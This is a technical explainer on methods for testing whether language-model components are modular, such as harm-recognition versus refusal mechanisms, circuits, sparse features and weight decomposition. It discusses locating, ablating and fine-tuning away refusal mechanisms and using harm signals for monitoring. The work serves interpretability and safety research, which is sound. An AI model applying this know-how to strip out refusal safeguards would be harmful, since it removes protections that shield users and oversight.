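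Researchers can also read a signal that they can't change selectively. Suppose every activation has two coordinates. The first varies with the topic, between −20 and 20, and the second is 1 on harmful prompts and −1 on harmless ones. A probe on the second coordinate separates the prompts perfectly. But both groups vary most along the first coordinate, so a comparison of their main directions finds almost complete overlap. Ponkshe and colleagues made this kind of comparison with 5,000 prompts from each dataset. Harmful prompts sometimes overlapped more with maths problems than with other harmful prompts, which is compatible with a clear harm signal in a direction of low variance.

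Reading a harm signal is also easier in practice than steering with it. In a model with 1.5 billion parameters, *Breaking Refusal in the First Half* (2026) found a harm signal that identified every harmful prompt in the test without false alarms, but strengthening it could not restore refusals of harmful requests without making the model refuse many harmless ones. Zhao and colleagues built a classifier from Qwen2's harmfulness signal. It correctly classified 75% of harmful prompts that had persuaded the model to comply, compared with 17.8% for Llama Guard 3, a dedicated guard model. These results support using such signals for monitoring, which needs less separation than editing does.

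Separate modules that work in a chain still interact, so someone looking for parallel modules would reject the claim that they are separate, while someone looking for a chain would accept it on the same data.

### Assessing one claim

"Harm recognition and refusal are separate modules" is a good claim to take through the steps in the earlier sections. The evidence favours a chain, so a testable version could read as follows: *one group of components recognises harmful requests and sends a signal to a second group, which produces the refusal, and damage to either group changes how well the other does its own job by less than 2 points.*

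As with any chain, the researcher needs a pure measure for each group as well as the refusal rate. These could be how often the model correctly judges whether a request is harmful, with neutral labels for the answers, and how often it refuses when given a fixed harm signal. With invented numbers, the claim predicts:

| Damaged group | Correct judgements of harm (%) | Refusal of harmful requests (%) | Refusal with a fixed harm signal (%) |
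|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 95 | 95 | 95 |
| Recognition | 50 | 10 | 95 |
| Refusal | 95 | 10 | 10 |

If a single module did both jobs, damage to it would lower all three measures.

The best evidence so far concerns the bottom left cell. Zhao and colleagues found that fine-tuning models to accept harmful instructions barely changed their internal harmfulness signal. This result is more informative than one from ablating a late layer, because fine-tuning can change every layer and so could have removed the signal. But a probe can read a signal that the model no longer uses, so the test should also require the fine-tuned model to answer the question about harm.

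No published study appears to have measured the right-hand cell in the middle row, which matters most for the other half of the claim. Adding the harmfulness direction shows that recognition can trigger refusal, but not that the refusal group would still work normally if recognition were damaged and the researcher supplied its signal.

| Step | What researchers have done | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
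| State the claim | Defined directions for harmfulness and refusal | Groups of components, and a limit on side effects fixed in advance |
| Disable one part at a time | Added or subtracted directions, and fine-tuned refusal away | Ablation of each group with a separate measure for each |
| Disable parts together | Ablated several refusal directions at once | Interactions, and a test of whether one signal carries all the influence |
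| Look for backups | Found several refusal directions | Ablation of recognition with all known refusal routes held fixed |
| Compare with controls | Used random directions | Changes of equal size at the same place |
| Attach an error rate | Reported average effects and some intervals | Equivalence tests for the cells that should not change |

This evidence gives a developer good reason to monitor the harmfulness signal separately from refusals, since the signal often remains when refusal fails. It gives much weaker support for editing the refusal mechanism on the assumption that nothing else will change. Measuring the missing cell would not require a large experiment. About 860 independent requests would probably be enough if 4% of the outcomes flipped, as in the earlier equivalence example, and the true average effect were zero.

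## How the tests compare with circuit evidence

Researchers have mapped circuits for completing names, copying text, comparing years and several other small tasks. A circuit describes how a network carries out one task. To count as a module, it must also not affect other tasks, and the usual tests for circuits don't check that. Finding a circuit for refusal, for example, would not prove that refusal is a separate module.

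### How researchers find a circuit

A circuit search treats the network as a graph, usually with attention heads and MLP blocks as nodes. A connection runs from each node to every later node that can read its output from the residual stream. Pythia-1.4B, one of the small language models that Makou and colleagues studied, has 80,581 such connections.

The main tool is activation patching, which takes three runs:

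1. Run the original prompt, such as a harmful request, and store every activation.
2. Run a contrasting prompt, such as a similar but harmless request, and store its activations too.
3. Run one of the two prompts again, but give one component the activation it had on the other prompt.

Putting the contrasting activation into the original run is a form of ablation that tests whether the behaviour depends on the component. Putting the original activation into the contrasting run tests whether the component is enough to restore the behaviour.

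Makou and colleagues used a search called ACDC, which patches one connection at a time and deletes it if the output changes by less than a threshold. The remaining connections form the circuit, and in Pythia-1.4B they made up about 2.8% of the total. Searches of this kind average their measurements over many prompts. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) points out that this assumes, without testing, that a single mechanism handles the whole task. If a model refused requests about weapons in one way and requests about fraud in another, the search would still return one circuit.

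### Faithfulness, completeness and minimality

Researchers judge a circuit by patching everything outside it and running what is left. The circuit is faithful if it behaves like the full network, for example if the average difference between their scores is small. It is minimal if none of its parts is redundant.

Completeness is harder to test. A faithful circuit can omit parts that would matter if something else failed, so researchers remove the same set of parts K from the circuit and from the full network and compare the results. The circuit is complete if, for every K,

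score(circuit without K) ≈ score(network without K)

Unlike a modularity test, a good circuit shows which parts of a network perform a task and in what order. In the copying circuits that Makou and colleagues found, some heads record which token came before the current one, and later heads use this record to find the earlier passage and copy its next token. A modularity test on all these heads together could show that ablating them stops copying without affecting arithmetic, but not that copying has these two steps.

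Faithfulness, completeness and minimality are all judged on a single task, so a circuit for refusal could meet all three criteria and still consist entirely of parts that the model also needs for mathematics. A circuit may also depend on parts outside it. When those parts are patched with their activations from a second prompt, they still supply whatever the two prompts have in common. A component that tracks grammar the same way on both prompts can therefore be essential without belonging to the circuit.

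The circuits that Li and Subramani found for different tasks had many MLP blocks in common. In Llama-3.2-3B, the circuits for all six tasks shared 17 components, 14 of them MLP blocks. The choice of search method affected the circuits more than the choice of task did. Circuits that one method found for two different tasks had an average overlap (components in both divided by components in either) of 0.56, while circuits that two methods found for the same task had an overlap of 0.23.

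Vaidyanathan, Urbaniak and colleagues (2026), in *Slaying the Hydra*, add a measure of harm to other tasks. They first define "kill", the damage from patching the circuit as a share of the damage from patching every head. Then

net = min(1, kill on the circuit's own task) − average of max(0, kill on each other task)

A circuit's net score is 1 if patching it disables its own task and spares the others. In Qwen3-1.7B, one gradient-based search matched the best methods at disabling the circuit's own task for four of five tasks. But its net score was negative for three of the five, meaning that patching the heads it ranked highest harmed the other tasks more, on average, than the circuit's own. Even with the best settings for each task, the researchers' own method averaged a net score of 0.54 over 15 combinations of model and task. This is below 1 partly because the average gives a lot of weight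 to circuits of only a few heads.

Net is the closest of these measures to a modularity test, but it averages over the other tasks. If patching a circuit does 40% of the possible damage to one other task and none to the remaining three, the average penalty is only 0.1. A claim about modules would need a limit on the damage to each of the other tasks.

### The first suite of formal tests

*Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* (Shi, Beltran-Velez et al., 2024) proposed the first suite of formal statistical tests for circuits. Three of the tests compare a circuit with an ideal.

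The equivalence test is based on the idea that the circuit and the full network should each score higher than the other on about half of the prompts. The null hypothesis is that the circuit scores higher on between 40% and 60% of them. The test ignores the size of the differences, so a circuit that scored 0.001 lower than the network on every prompt would fail.

**Independence.** If the circuit contains everything relevant to the task, removing it should leave a network whose scores are unrelated to the original ones. Shi and colleagues measure the relationship with the Hilbert–Schmidt independence criterion (HSIC), which can detect relationships that an ordinary correlation misses. For every pair of prompts i and j, let Kᵢⱼ be the similarity of the full network's two scores and Lᵢⱼ the similarity of the two scores after the circuit is removed. A common measure of similarity is exp(−(difference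 in scores)² ÷ 2ρ²), where ρ sets how close two scores must be to count as similar. After shifting both tables so that every row and column averages zero,

HSIC = (1/n²) Σ KᵢⱼLᵢⱼ, summed over all pairs of the n prompts

HSIC is high when pairs of prompts with similar scores in one network also have similar scores in the other. Suppose the full network scores 1, 1, 0, 0 on four prompts, and similarity is 1 for equal scores and 0 for unequal ones. If the damaged network also scores 1, 1, 0, 0, HSIC is 0.25. If it scores 1, 0, 1, 0, HSIC is 0.

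HSIC is rarely exactly zero on real data, so Shi and colleagues use a permutation test. They shuffle the full network's scores among the prompts many times and recalculate HSIC each time. The p-value is the share of shuffles with a higher HSIC than the real data.

The minimality test compares the effect of removing each connection in a circuit with the effect of removing one assumed to be useless. To get useless connections, the researchers create "inflated" circuits by adding a random path to the original circuit, then remove one of that path's connections and measure how much the score changes. They judge a connection in the original circuit unnecessary if, after correcting for testing many connections, they can reject the hypothesis that removing it has a larger effect than at least 90% of these random removals.

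Shi and colleagues applied the tests to six published circuits. Two came from networks built with the Tracr compiler. The other four came from trained transformers and perform one task each: copying a repeated sequence (induction), completing the documentation of a Python function, naming a year later than a given one, and the "Mary and John" task from the section on wrong verdicts.

| Circuit | Circuit beats network (% of prompts) | Equivalence | Independence (p-value) | Minimality |
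|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two compiled circuits | Always tied | Met | Met (1.00) | Met |
| Induction | 3 | Not met | Met (0.67) | Met |
| Python documentation | 10 | Not met | Not met (0.01) | Unclear |
| Later year | 7 | Not met | Not met (0.00) | Not met |
| Mary and John | 24 | Not met | Not met (0.01) | Not met |

The paper's results table is easy to misread because its caption describes a tick as a rejected null hypothesis, while in the text a tick means the circuit passed. In all three tests the null hypothesis is that the circuit meets the ideal, so a rejection would be a failure. The p-values are consistent with the text. For example, induction has a tick for independence with p = 0.67, which is far from a rejection. The paper is also inconsistent about the Python circuit. The table and main text list it as minimal, but an appendix reports that fewer than half of its connections differ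 significantly from the random ones.

Meeting an ideal here only means that the test did not reject it, which is weak support when the test may have little power. Shi and colleagues did not measure how often their tests miss a real departure from the ideal. The induction data had only 40 sequences, and HSIC was 0.001 for both induction and the Mary and John task, but only the Mary and John result was significant. The small sample could explain why induction passed, although HSIC values from different tasks are not strictly comparable.

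This kind of independence also differs from independence between modules. The test compares the full network with the same network minus the circuit, on a single task. If modules are separate, the result on a second task should be the opposite, because removing the refusal group should leave every maths score unchanged, making the scores before and after as closely related as possible. The test can mislead even on one task. A constant score is independent of any other score, so a damaged network that still did equally well on every prompt would meet the ideal despite having kept the ability.

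### Comparing a circuit with random circuits

Few circuits from trained networks can meet these ideals, so Shi and colleagues also offer two more flexible tests. One checks whether the circuit is more faithful than at least 90% of random circuits. They used 100 random circuits, so a candidate must beat at least 96 to pass at the 5% level. The circuits for later years and for Mary and John were significantly more faithful than random circuits containing 90% of the model's connections. Even random circuits that large can be easy to beat, because they can leave out connections the task needs. If a task needs 50 connections and a random circuit includes each with probability 0.9, the random circuit includes all 50 only about 0.5% of the time.

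The other flexible test checks whether removing the circuit does more damage than removing a random circuit of the same size. All four circuits from trained networks passed when the random circuits came from the rest of the network, but the Python circuit failed when the random circuits could include parts of it.

Surprisingly, in the later-years and Mary-and-John tasks, removing the circuit by patching its activations changed the model's behaviour more than patching the entire network did. This happened when the replacement activations came from a contrasting prompt, but not when they were zeros, so Shi and colleagues warn against judging a circuit only by the damage its removal causes.

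They also removed connections from the published circuits, starting with those that mattered least. The circuit for later years stayed just as faithful after losing about half of its connections, and the Mary and John circuit after losing about 20%. A developer who protected or deleted every part of such a circuit would interfere with many parts that the task doesn't need.

### How much circuits vary from one search to the next

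Shi and colleagues' tests start from a given circuit. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, measured how much a circuit depends on the data and settings used to find it. They first calculated the exact effect of each connection in GPT-2 small on individual prompts. The standard deviation across prompts was often about half the mean effect. It often exceeded the mean when they used a fast gradient-based approximation instead.

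They then repeated whole searches on three tasks in three models with up to about a billion parameters:

| What changed between searches | Average overlap between circuits | Prompts on which circuit and model disagreed |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts resampled from the same set | 0.56 | 44% |
| New prompts from the same source | 0.79 | 30% |
| Paraphrased prompts | 0.80 | 15% |

An overlap of 0.56 means that two circuits of equal size share about 72% of their connections. Resampling changed the circuits more than new prompts did, which is puzzling because resampling is meant to imitate drawing new data. Méloux and colleagues tentatively suggest calling a circuit stable only if its average overlap under resampling is above 0.8.

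Changing the search settings had even larger effects. In an instruction-trained Llama model with a billion parameters, the overlap between one setting's circuit and a median circuit fell to 0.09 for the later-year task and 0.07 for the Mary and John task. The effect is less dramatic than these figures suggest, because the circuits were tiny. For example, two circuits of nine and six connections that share one connection have an overlap of 0.07. The Mary and John circuits also disagreed with the model on at least 69% of prompts, so this is partly a comparison of poor circuits.

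A mathematical proof can establish a circuit's properties without relying on a sample of prompts. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) presents methods that search for circuits in image-recognition networks and guarantee properties such as minimality over a continuous range of inputs. Such a guarantee would still apply to only one circuit for one task.

If a circuit search finds different components when the prompts change, the groups it supplies for a modularity test are unreliable. A researcher who uses a circuit search to choose the refusal components should repeat the search on resampled prompts and test whether each resulting group is separable from the mathematics components. If the test result changes with the sample, the claim that refusal is separable from mathematics is not yet reliable enough to act on.

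### Different circuits can carry out the same computation

Variation between circuits does not always mean that the network's computation varies. Makou and colleagues extracted 75 circuits from five Pythia models, changing only how common the copied tokens were. In Pythia-1.4B, circuits for different frequency bands overlapped by 0.37 on average, but circuits from repeated searches within one band overlapped by only 0.39. Across the five models, the difference between the two overlaps was statistically reliable but never exceeded 0.032.

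To test whether the differences mattered, the researchers started with the connections that every band's circuit shared, then added those found for only one band. If the added connections were specialised, they should help that band most. The researchers measured

transfer efficiency = average gain on the other bands ÷ gain on the band's own prompts

In Pythia-1.4B, the added connections raised accuracy by 76 points on their own band and 73 points on the others, a transfer efficiency of 97%. The lowest transfer efficiency among the five models was 81%. The connections specific to one band had 0% accuracy by themselves.

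Repeated searches gave a similar result. In Pythia-1.4B, only 21–27% of the connections appeared in all three searches for the same band, yet circuits from different searches performed almost equally well on one another's test prompts. Removing a circuit nearly always reduced accuracy to 0%, so each circuit passed the usual necessity test even though many other circuits would have performed the same task.

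To check that the test did not always find circuits interchangeable, the researchers also trained ten small transformers on a task with two rules. A cue at the start of the prompt determined whether the network had to copy a token from the prompt or recall a memorised answer. Seven networks learned both rules. In six of these, ablating the attention heads in the last three layers impaired copying but not recall, while ablating the MLP blocks in those layers impaired recall but not copying. The researchers used this double dissociation to establish that the two rules relied on different parts of the network.

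In these six networks, circuits for different rules overlapped by 0.21 on average, compared with 0.79 for circuits found by repeated searches on the same rule. Connections specific to one rule did not help with the other, with an average transfer efficiency of −6%. The method can therefore detect separate mechanisms, at least in small networks where the separation is almost complete.

Low overlap between two circuits is therefore weak evidence for separate modules. High overlap is also weak evidence against them because, as Li and Subramani note, two tasks can use different signals within the same head.

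### When circuit evidence and an interaction test disagree

Suppose a harm detector feeds a group of heads that write refusals, and a group of backup heads takes over if the writers fail. With invented numbers, the log-odds margin for refusal is:

| Condition | Margin in the full network |
|---|---|
| Intact | 6 |
| Writers off | 5 |
| Backups off | 6 |
| Both off | 0 |

A search could return a circuit made of the detector and the writers. This circuit has a margin of 6 when run by itself, so it is perfectly faithful, and it is minimal if removing any part lowers the margin. It also seems complete, because the backups do nothing in the intact network. But the interaction between writers and backups is 6 − 5 − 6 + 0 = −5, so an interaction test would reject the claim that the two groups contribute separately to refusal.

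The completeness criterion would also detect the problem if someone tried removing the writers. The circuit's margin is then 0, while the full network's is 5.

The Mary and John circuit resembles this case, although its backups contribute something even in the intact model. When Vaidyanathan and colleagues patched its groups of heads in the ordinary way, the backups appeared more important (an effect of 0.74) than the main heads (0.14). They then averaged over many sets of patched heads while holding some later heads at their original outputs, which limits self-repair. This reversed the order, with an effect of 1.16 for the main heads and 0.60 for the backups. Gong and colleagues started from a version of the circuit without the backups and lowered its incompleteness score from 0.47 to 0.24 by adding the heads their search identified.

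In the refusal example, the circuit evidence correctly shows that the intact network refuses through the writers, which act on a signal from the detector. A developer could reasonably monitor those heads to track refusal during normal use. The interaction test correctly predicts the effects of changing the network. Deleting the writers would barely reduce refusal, and a developer who reused the backups for another purpose would see no change in refusal until the writers failed.

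## How the tests compare with sparse-feature evidence

Most of the circuits in the previous section consist of attention heads and MLP blocks, and two tasks can use different signals within the same head. Sparse features are finer components, but they come from a second model trained on the network's activations. If one feature is active on refusals and another on equations, the network doesn't necessarily handle the two separately, because the second model may have introduced part of the separation.

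### Training a sparse autoencoder

A sparse autoencoder takes an activation h from one place in the network, converts it into a longer list of numbers z that are mostly zero, and rebuilds h from the list:

z = f(W_enc h + b_enc)

ĥ = W_dec z + b_dec

The function f sets small or negative values to zero. Each zᵢ is the activation of one feature, and the i-th column of W_dec, written dᵢ, is the direction that this feature adds to the rebuilt activation. A common training loss, which *Position* (2025) describes in an introduction to the method, is

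loss = ‖h − ĥ‖² + λ Σ |zᵢ|, averaged over many activations

The first term penalises reconstruction errors, the second penalises active features, and λ sets the balance. Some versions instead learn a threshold for each feature and keep the feature at zero below it. The network's own weights don't change. *Interventional Training Reduces Causal Bypass in In-Context Introspection* (2026) therefore describes these features as entries in a dictionary fitted afterwards, not native parts of the model.

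This loss does not depend on what the network does when someone removes a feature, so training does not measure whether one feature can be changed without disturbing the others.

### Transcoders and attribution graphs

A sparse autoencoder uses sparse features to represent the activations at one place in a network. A transcoder uses them to approximate a computation, predicting an MLP block's output from its input. In a cross-layer transcoder, each feature can contribute to the predicted outputs of several layers.

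Researchers use these features to draw an attribution graph, which links the features active on one prompt to the later features they influence. If feature s writes in direction d_s and feature t reads from direction e_t, then

direct contribution of s to t = z_s (d_s · e_t)

provided that the attention patterns and the rescaling step stay as they were on that prompt.

These contributions add up, but the threshold can still make the features interact. Suppose two features each contribute 2 to feature t, whose activation equals its total input if that exceeds a threshold and is zero otherwise. With a threshold of 1, t's activation is 4 when both features are on, 2 when one is on and 0 when neither is, so the interaction is zero. With a threshold of 3, the activation is 4 when both are on and 0 otherwise, so the interaction is 4. The attribution graph has the same two links of strength 2 in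 both cases, so telling them apart requires switching the features off.

Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) object more broadly, in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, that a transcoder's functions have a different form from the network's own layers, so it is hard to trace the transcoder's features back to the weights or to predict how the network will behave on other kinds of text.

### What a separate "refusal" feature shows

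The number of features for a concept depends partly on the size of the dictionary. Suppose requests about weapons have the activation u + 0.5v and requests about fraud have u − 0.5v, where u and v are perpendicular directions of length 1. A small dictionary might have one harm feature, u, which leaves a squared error of 0.25 on every request. A larger dictionary can have a feature for each topic, which removes the error and still needs only one active feature per request. This is called feature splitting. The network hasn't changed, but with the larger dictionary it seems to have two kinds of harm detection.

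Bushnaq and colleagues saw this pattern when they trained transcoders on a small language model. As they increased the dictionary from about 4,000 to 32,000 features, the number of features in use grew almost in proportion.

The penalty on active features can also cause absorption, in which a specific feature replaces a general one on some inputs. Suppose most harmful requests have the activation u, while requests about weapons, which are always harmful, have u + w, where u and w are perpendicular unit vectors. The natural features are u for harm and w for weapons. On a weapons request, both are active with strength 1, so the penalty is 2λ. If the weapons feature points along (u + w)/√2 instead, it can reconstruct the activation alone, with a penalty of 1.41λ. Both dictionaries are exact, so the second has the lower loss. The harm feature is then inactive on weapons requests, and ablating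 it would not affect their refusal. A researcher might therefore infer a separate mechanism for weapons, even though the network represents harm the same way in all these requests.

A feature's direction can be misleading too. In *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation*, Bal (2026) examined features whose directions matched known ones with a cosine of at least 0.90. In a well-trained autoencoder, 9% of these features were never active when the thing they supposedly represented was present. In a degraded one, up to 77% were never active when it was present. This can happen because the decoder sets a feature's direction, while the encoder determines when it is active.

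Feature labels need similar care. Researchers often name a feature after the texts that activate it, so a "deception" feature might be active when the model reads about a liar but have no effect when the model misleads a user. Even a correctly labelled feature can affect several behaviours. Through later layers, the same harm feature might influence whether the model refuses, whether it adds a warning and how formal it sounds, so ablating the feature would change all three.

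One control is to train the same kind of autoencoder on a network with random weights, which has learned no functions. If the random network's features look as distinct as the trained network's, the distinctness of the trained network's features is not evidence of learned modules.

### Testing whether features act independently

In *Behavioral Compositionality of Sparse Autoencoder Representations*, Ma, Mei and Sala (2026) applied an interaction test directly to features. They studied six behaviours, including copying and subject–verb agreement, in three models with 4 to 8 billion parameters. For each prompt, they took the 16 most active features at one layer and token, removed random subsets of them, and measured the behaviour each time. They kept everything else in the activation fixed, including the part the autoencoder failed to reconstruct. They fitted their predictions to 256 subsets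 and tested them on another 128.

Their main measure is the share of the variation in the score that adding up the features' individual effects can't explain. In the notation of the Fourier expansion,

SAR₁ = Σ c(T)² over sets of two or more features ÷ Σ c(T)² over all non-empty sets

Every crossing term involves at least two features, so the crossing share C is never larger than SAR₁, however the features are divided into two groups. For subject–verb agreement in Mistral-7B, the median SAR₁ was about 0.022, so on a typical prompt, terms that cross between any two groups of these features could account for at most about 2% of the variation.

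This is strong but narrow evidence for additive separability. It covers 16 features at one position, and none of the six behaviours was refusal. The layers were also about two-thirds to three-quarters of the way through the models, so less non-linear computation remained after them. SAR₁ would be exactly zero if the rest of the network were a linear function of the activation, and it was lower at late layers than at early ones in eight of nine comparisons. Additivity also doesn't rule out cross-effects, because the same feature could contribute to both agreement and arithmetic.

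Ma and colleagues tested whether any set of directions would do as well by replacing the 16 features' contributions with random mixtures that had the same total and spanned the same subspace. The learned features had a lower SAR₁ than the mixtures in all 18 combinations of model and behaviour. In the Mistral example, the mixtures scored 0.120. This is good evidence that the autoencoder's choice of directions matters, but the comparison may exaggerate how much. When half of the mixtures are on, about a sixth of the original features are present in negative amounts, which the autoencoder never produces, and another sixth in larger amounts than normal. These unnatural activations could cause some of the extra interactions.

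Adding features to a model may have different effects from removing them. In Llama-3.1 8B, Ma and colleagues tested 1,024 combinations of 16 published steering features, which developers add to activations to change a model's answers. On 1,400 exam questions, individual effects left 64% of the variation in the response unexplained. Allowing for interactions between pairs lowered this to 39%. These figures are not directly comparable with those from the main experiments, which used different features and a different measure, but they give developers a reason to test any combination of steering features they plan to use.

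A more accurate autoencoder doesn't necessarily have more independent features. Across six autoencoders for one small model, Ma and colleagues found almost no relationship between reconstruction error and how often the individual effects predicted a change in the wrong direction. SAR₁ was a better predictor, with correlations of 0.27 to 0.43.

*PolySAE* (2026) presents an autoencoder whose decoder includes products of features as well as individual features. The autoencoder models how features combine to form an activation, not how they combine to produce behaviour.

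*Beyond I'm Sorry, I Can't* (Prakash, Yeo and colleagues, 2026) reports evidence that Gemma-2-2B-IT and LLaMA-3.1-8B-IT have redundant refusal features that stay inactive unless other features are suppressed. A list of the features active during ordinary refusals would therefore omit these redundant ones, and testing the listed features one at a time could understate their importance.

### Decomposing weights instead of activations

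Activations are the results of a computation, while weights help to carry it out. *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (2025) presents a method for splitting a network's weights into components that add up to the original. Bushnaq and colleagues extended this approach to a language model with 67 million parameters. They write each weight matrix as

W = Σ u_c v_cᵀ + Δ

Each term in the sum reads the activation along one direction, v_c, and writes along another, u_c. The leftover Δ is a separate component.

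A second network estimates which pieces the model needs for each token. Training rewards this network for marking few pieces as needed, but also requires the model's output to stay nearly the same when the other pieces are wholly or partly ablated, both in random combinations and in combinations chosen to change the output as much as possible.

This builds joint ablation into the method. If two pieces cancel each other, ablating both leaves the output unchanged, but ablating only one changes it, so both count as needed. The requirement also discourages splitting, because narrow pieces marked as unneeded would often remain switched on and spoil the output. When Bushnaq and colleagues varied the number of available pieces from half to four times the original, the number in use stayed between 6,500 and 7,000.

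In the main decomposition, the model needed an average of 205 of about 10,000 active pieces for each token. Using only those pieces raised the prediction loss from 2.71 to 2.94, a level the original model had reached after about 12% of its training. Randomly ablating part of each unneeded piece raised the loss to 2.84. Partial ablations chosen to be harmful did much more damage. After 20 steps of searching for a harmful combination, the divergence from the original model's predictions was 0.83, and after 320 steps it was 40.

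Removing some combinations of supposedly unneeded pieces ruins the output. Bushnaq and colleagues reply that these combinations are extremely rare, and that a short description that leaves them out still predicts nearly every case of interest. This is a reasonable defence for someone who wants to understand the model's usual behaviour, but it is less reassuring for a developer who wants to delete pieces and might happen to choose a harmful combination.

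Bushnaq and colleagues' method also assumes one kind of modularity, that a network uses different mechanisms on different inputs. Finding pieces that are active on different inputs is therefore weak evidence for that assumption. A better test is how well the needed pieces reproduce the model's output.

In one attention layer, they found a pair of pieces that directs attention to recent tokens in several heads at once. Using heads as components would therefore split this function among several components.

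### Going back to neurons

A common reason for looking beyond neurons is that a single neuron often responds to unrelated concepts, as the first section explained. Several researchers now think this problem is smaller than it seemed. Cammarata argues in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that the field misread its best-known examples of such neurons, and that researchers can study most neurons directly.

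Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model. Ablating the weakest 92.2% of its neuron activations on each run raised its prediction loss by only 2.9%. In a test against random text, another model used short written descriptions of the neurons to predict with 95% accuracy whether a neuron would be active in a passage. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, found that a neuron added two unrelated concepts to a model's output at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled.

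Using neurons avoids the objection that a second model created the components. But an easily described neuron can contribute to more than one behaviour. Shone and Dunlap found a neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct that adds the name "John" both for John the Ripper, a password-cracking tool, and for the author of the fourth Gospel. A developer who removed it to weaken the model's knowledge of hacking might also damage its knowledge of the Bible.

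### Features as the components of an interaction test

Checking for modules would be fairly easy with a complete and accurate list of a network's mechanisms, but no such list exists for a current language model. Lindsey (2026) writes in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Anthropic's interpretability team used to focus mainly on fully explaining networks. The team now gives more weight to work likely to help safety within about 18 months, partly because monitoring and investigating current models requires it. Google DeepMind's team made a similar change a year earlier, as Nanda, Engels and colleagues (2025) describe in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*.

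An interaction test can work with an incomplete list if the unexplained part is a component too. At one layer, a researcher can write the activation as

h = refusal features + maths features + all other features + constant + error

The error is whatever the autoencoder fails to reconstruct. The researcher then ablates the refusal features, the maths features and the error separately and together, and measures both behaviours each time. The table shows part of such a test, with invented numbers.

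| Condition | Log-odds margin for refusal |
|---|---|
| Intact | 6 |
| Refusal features off | 5 |
| Error replaced | 5.5 |
| Both | 1 |

The separate losses add up to 1.5, but the joint loss is 5, so the interaction is 6 − 5 − 5.5 + 1 = −3.5. The refusal features looked unimportant because the error contained a backup signal. A test that held the error fixed, as Ma and colleagues' test did, would have missed this.

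As in other ablations, replacing the error with its value on a similar harmless prompt is better than setting it to zero. The researcher should also compare the result with the effect of equally large random changes at the same place.

Splitting and absorption make a further check necessary. The researcher can group all the features related to refusal, then repeat the test with a dictionary of a different size. If refusal and maths are separable with 16,000 features but not with 64,000, the result depends on the dictionary, and a developer should not rely on it to edit the network.

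### Comparing the kinds of evidence

| Evidence | What it can show | What it can't show by itself |
|---|---|---|
| Ablating one group at a time | Which behaviours change when a group stops working | Dependence that backups hide |
| Ablating groups together | Whether the groups' effects add up on a given scale | What each group computes |
| Wiring | Which components are densely connected, without running the network | Whether the groups have different functions |
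| Circuits | Which parts carry out one task, and in what order | Whether other tasks need the same parts |
| Sparse features | Which signals are present at one place in the network | Whether the network uses them, or whether they can be changed separately |
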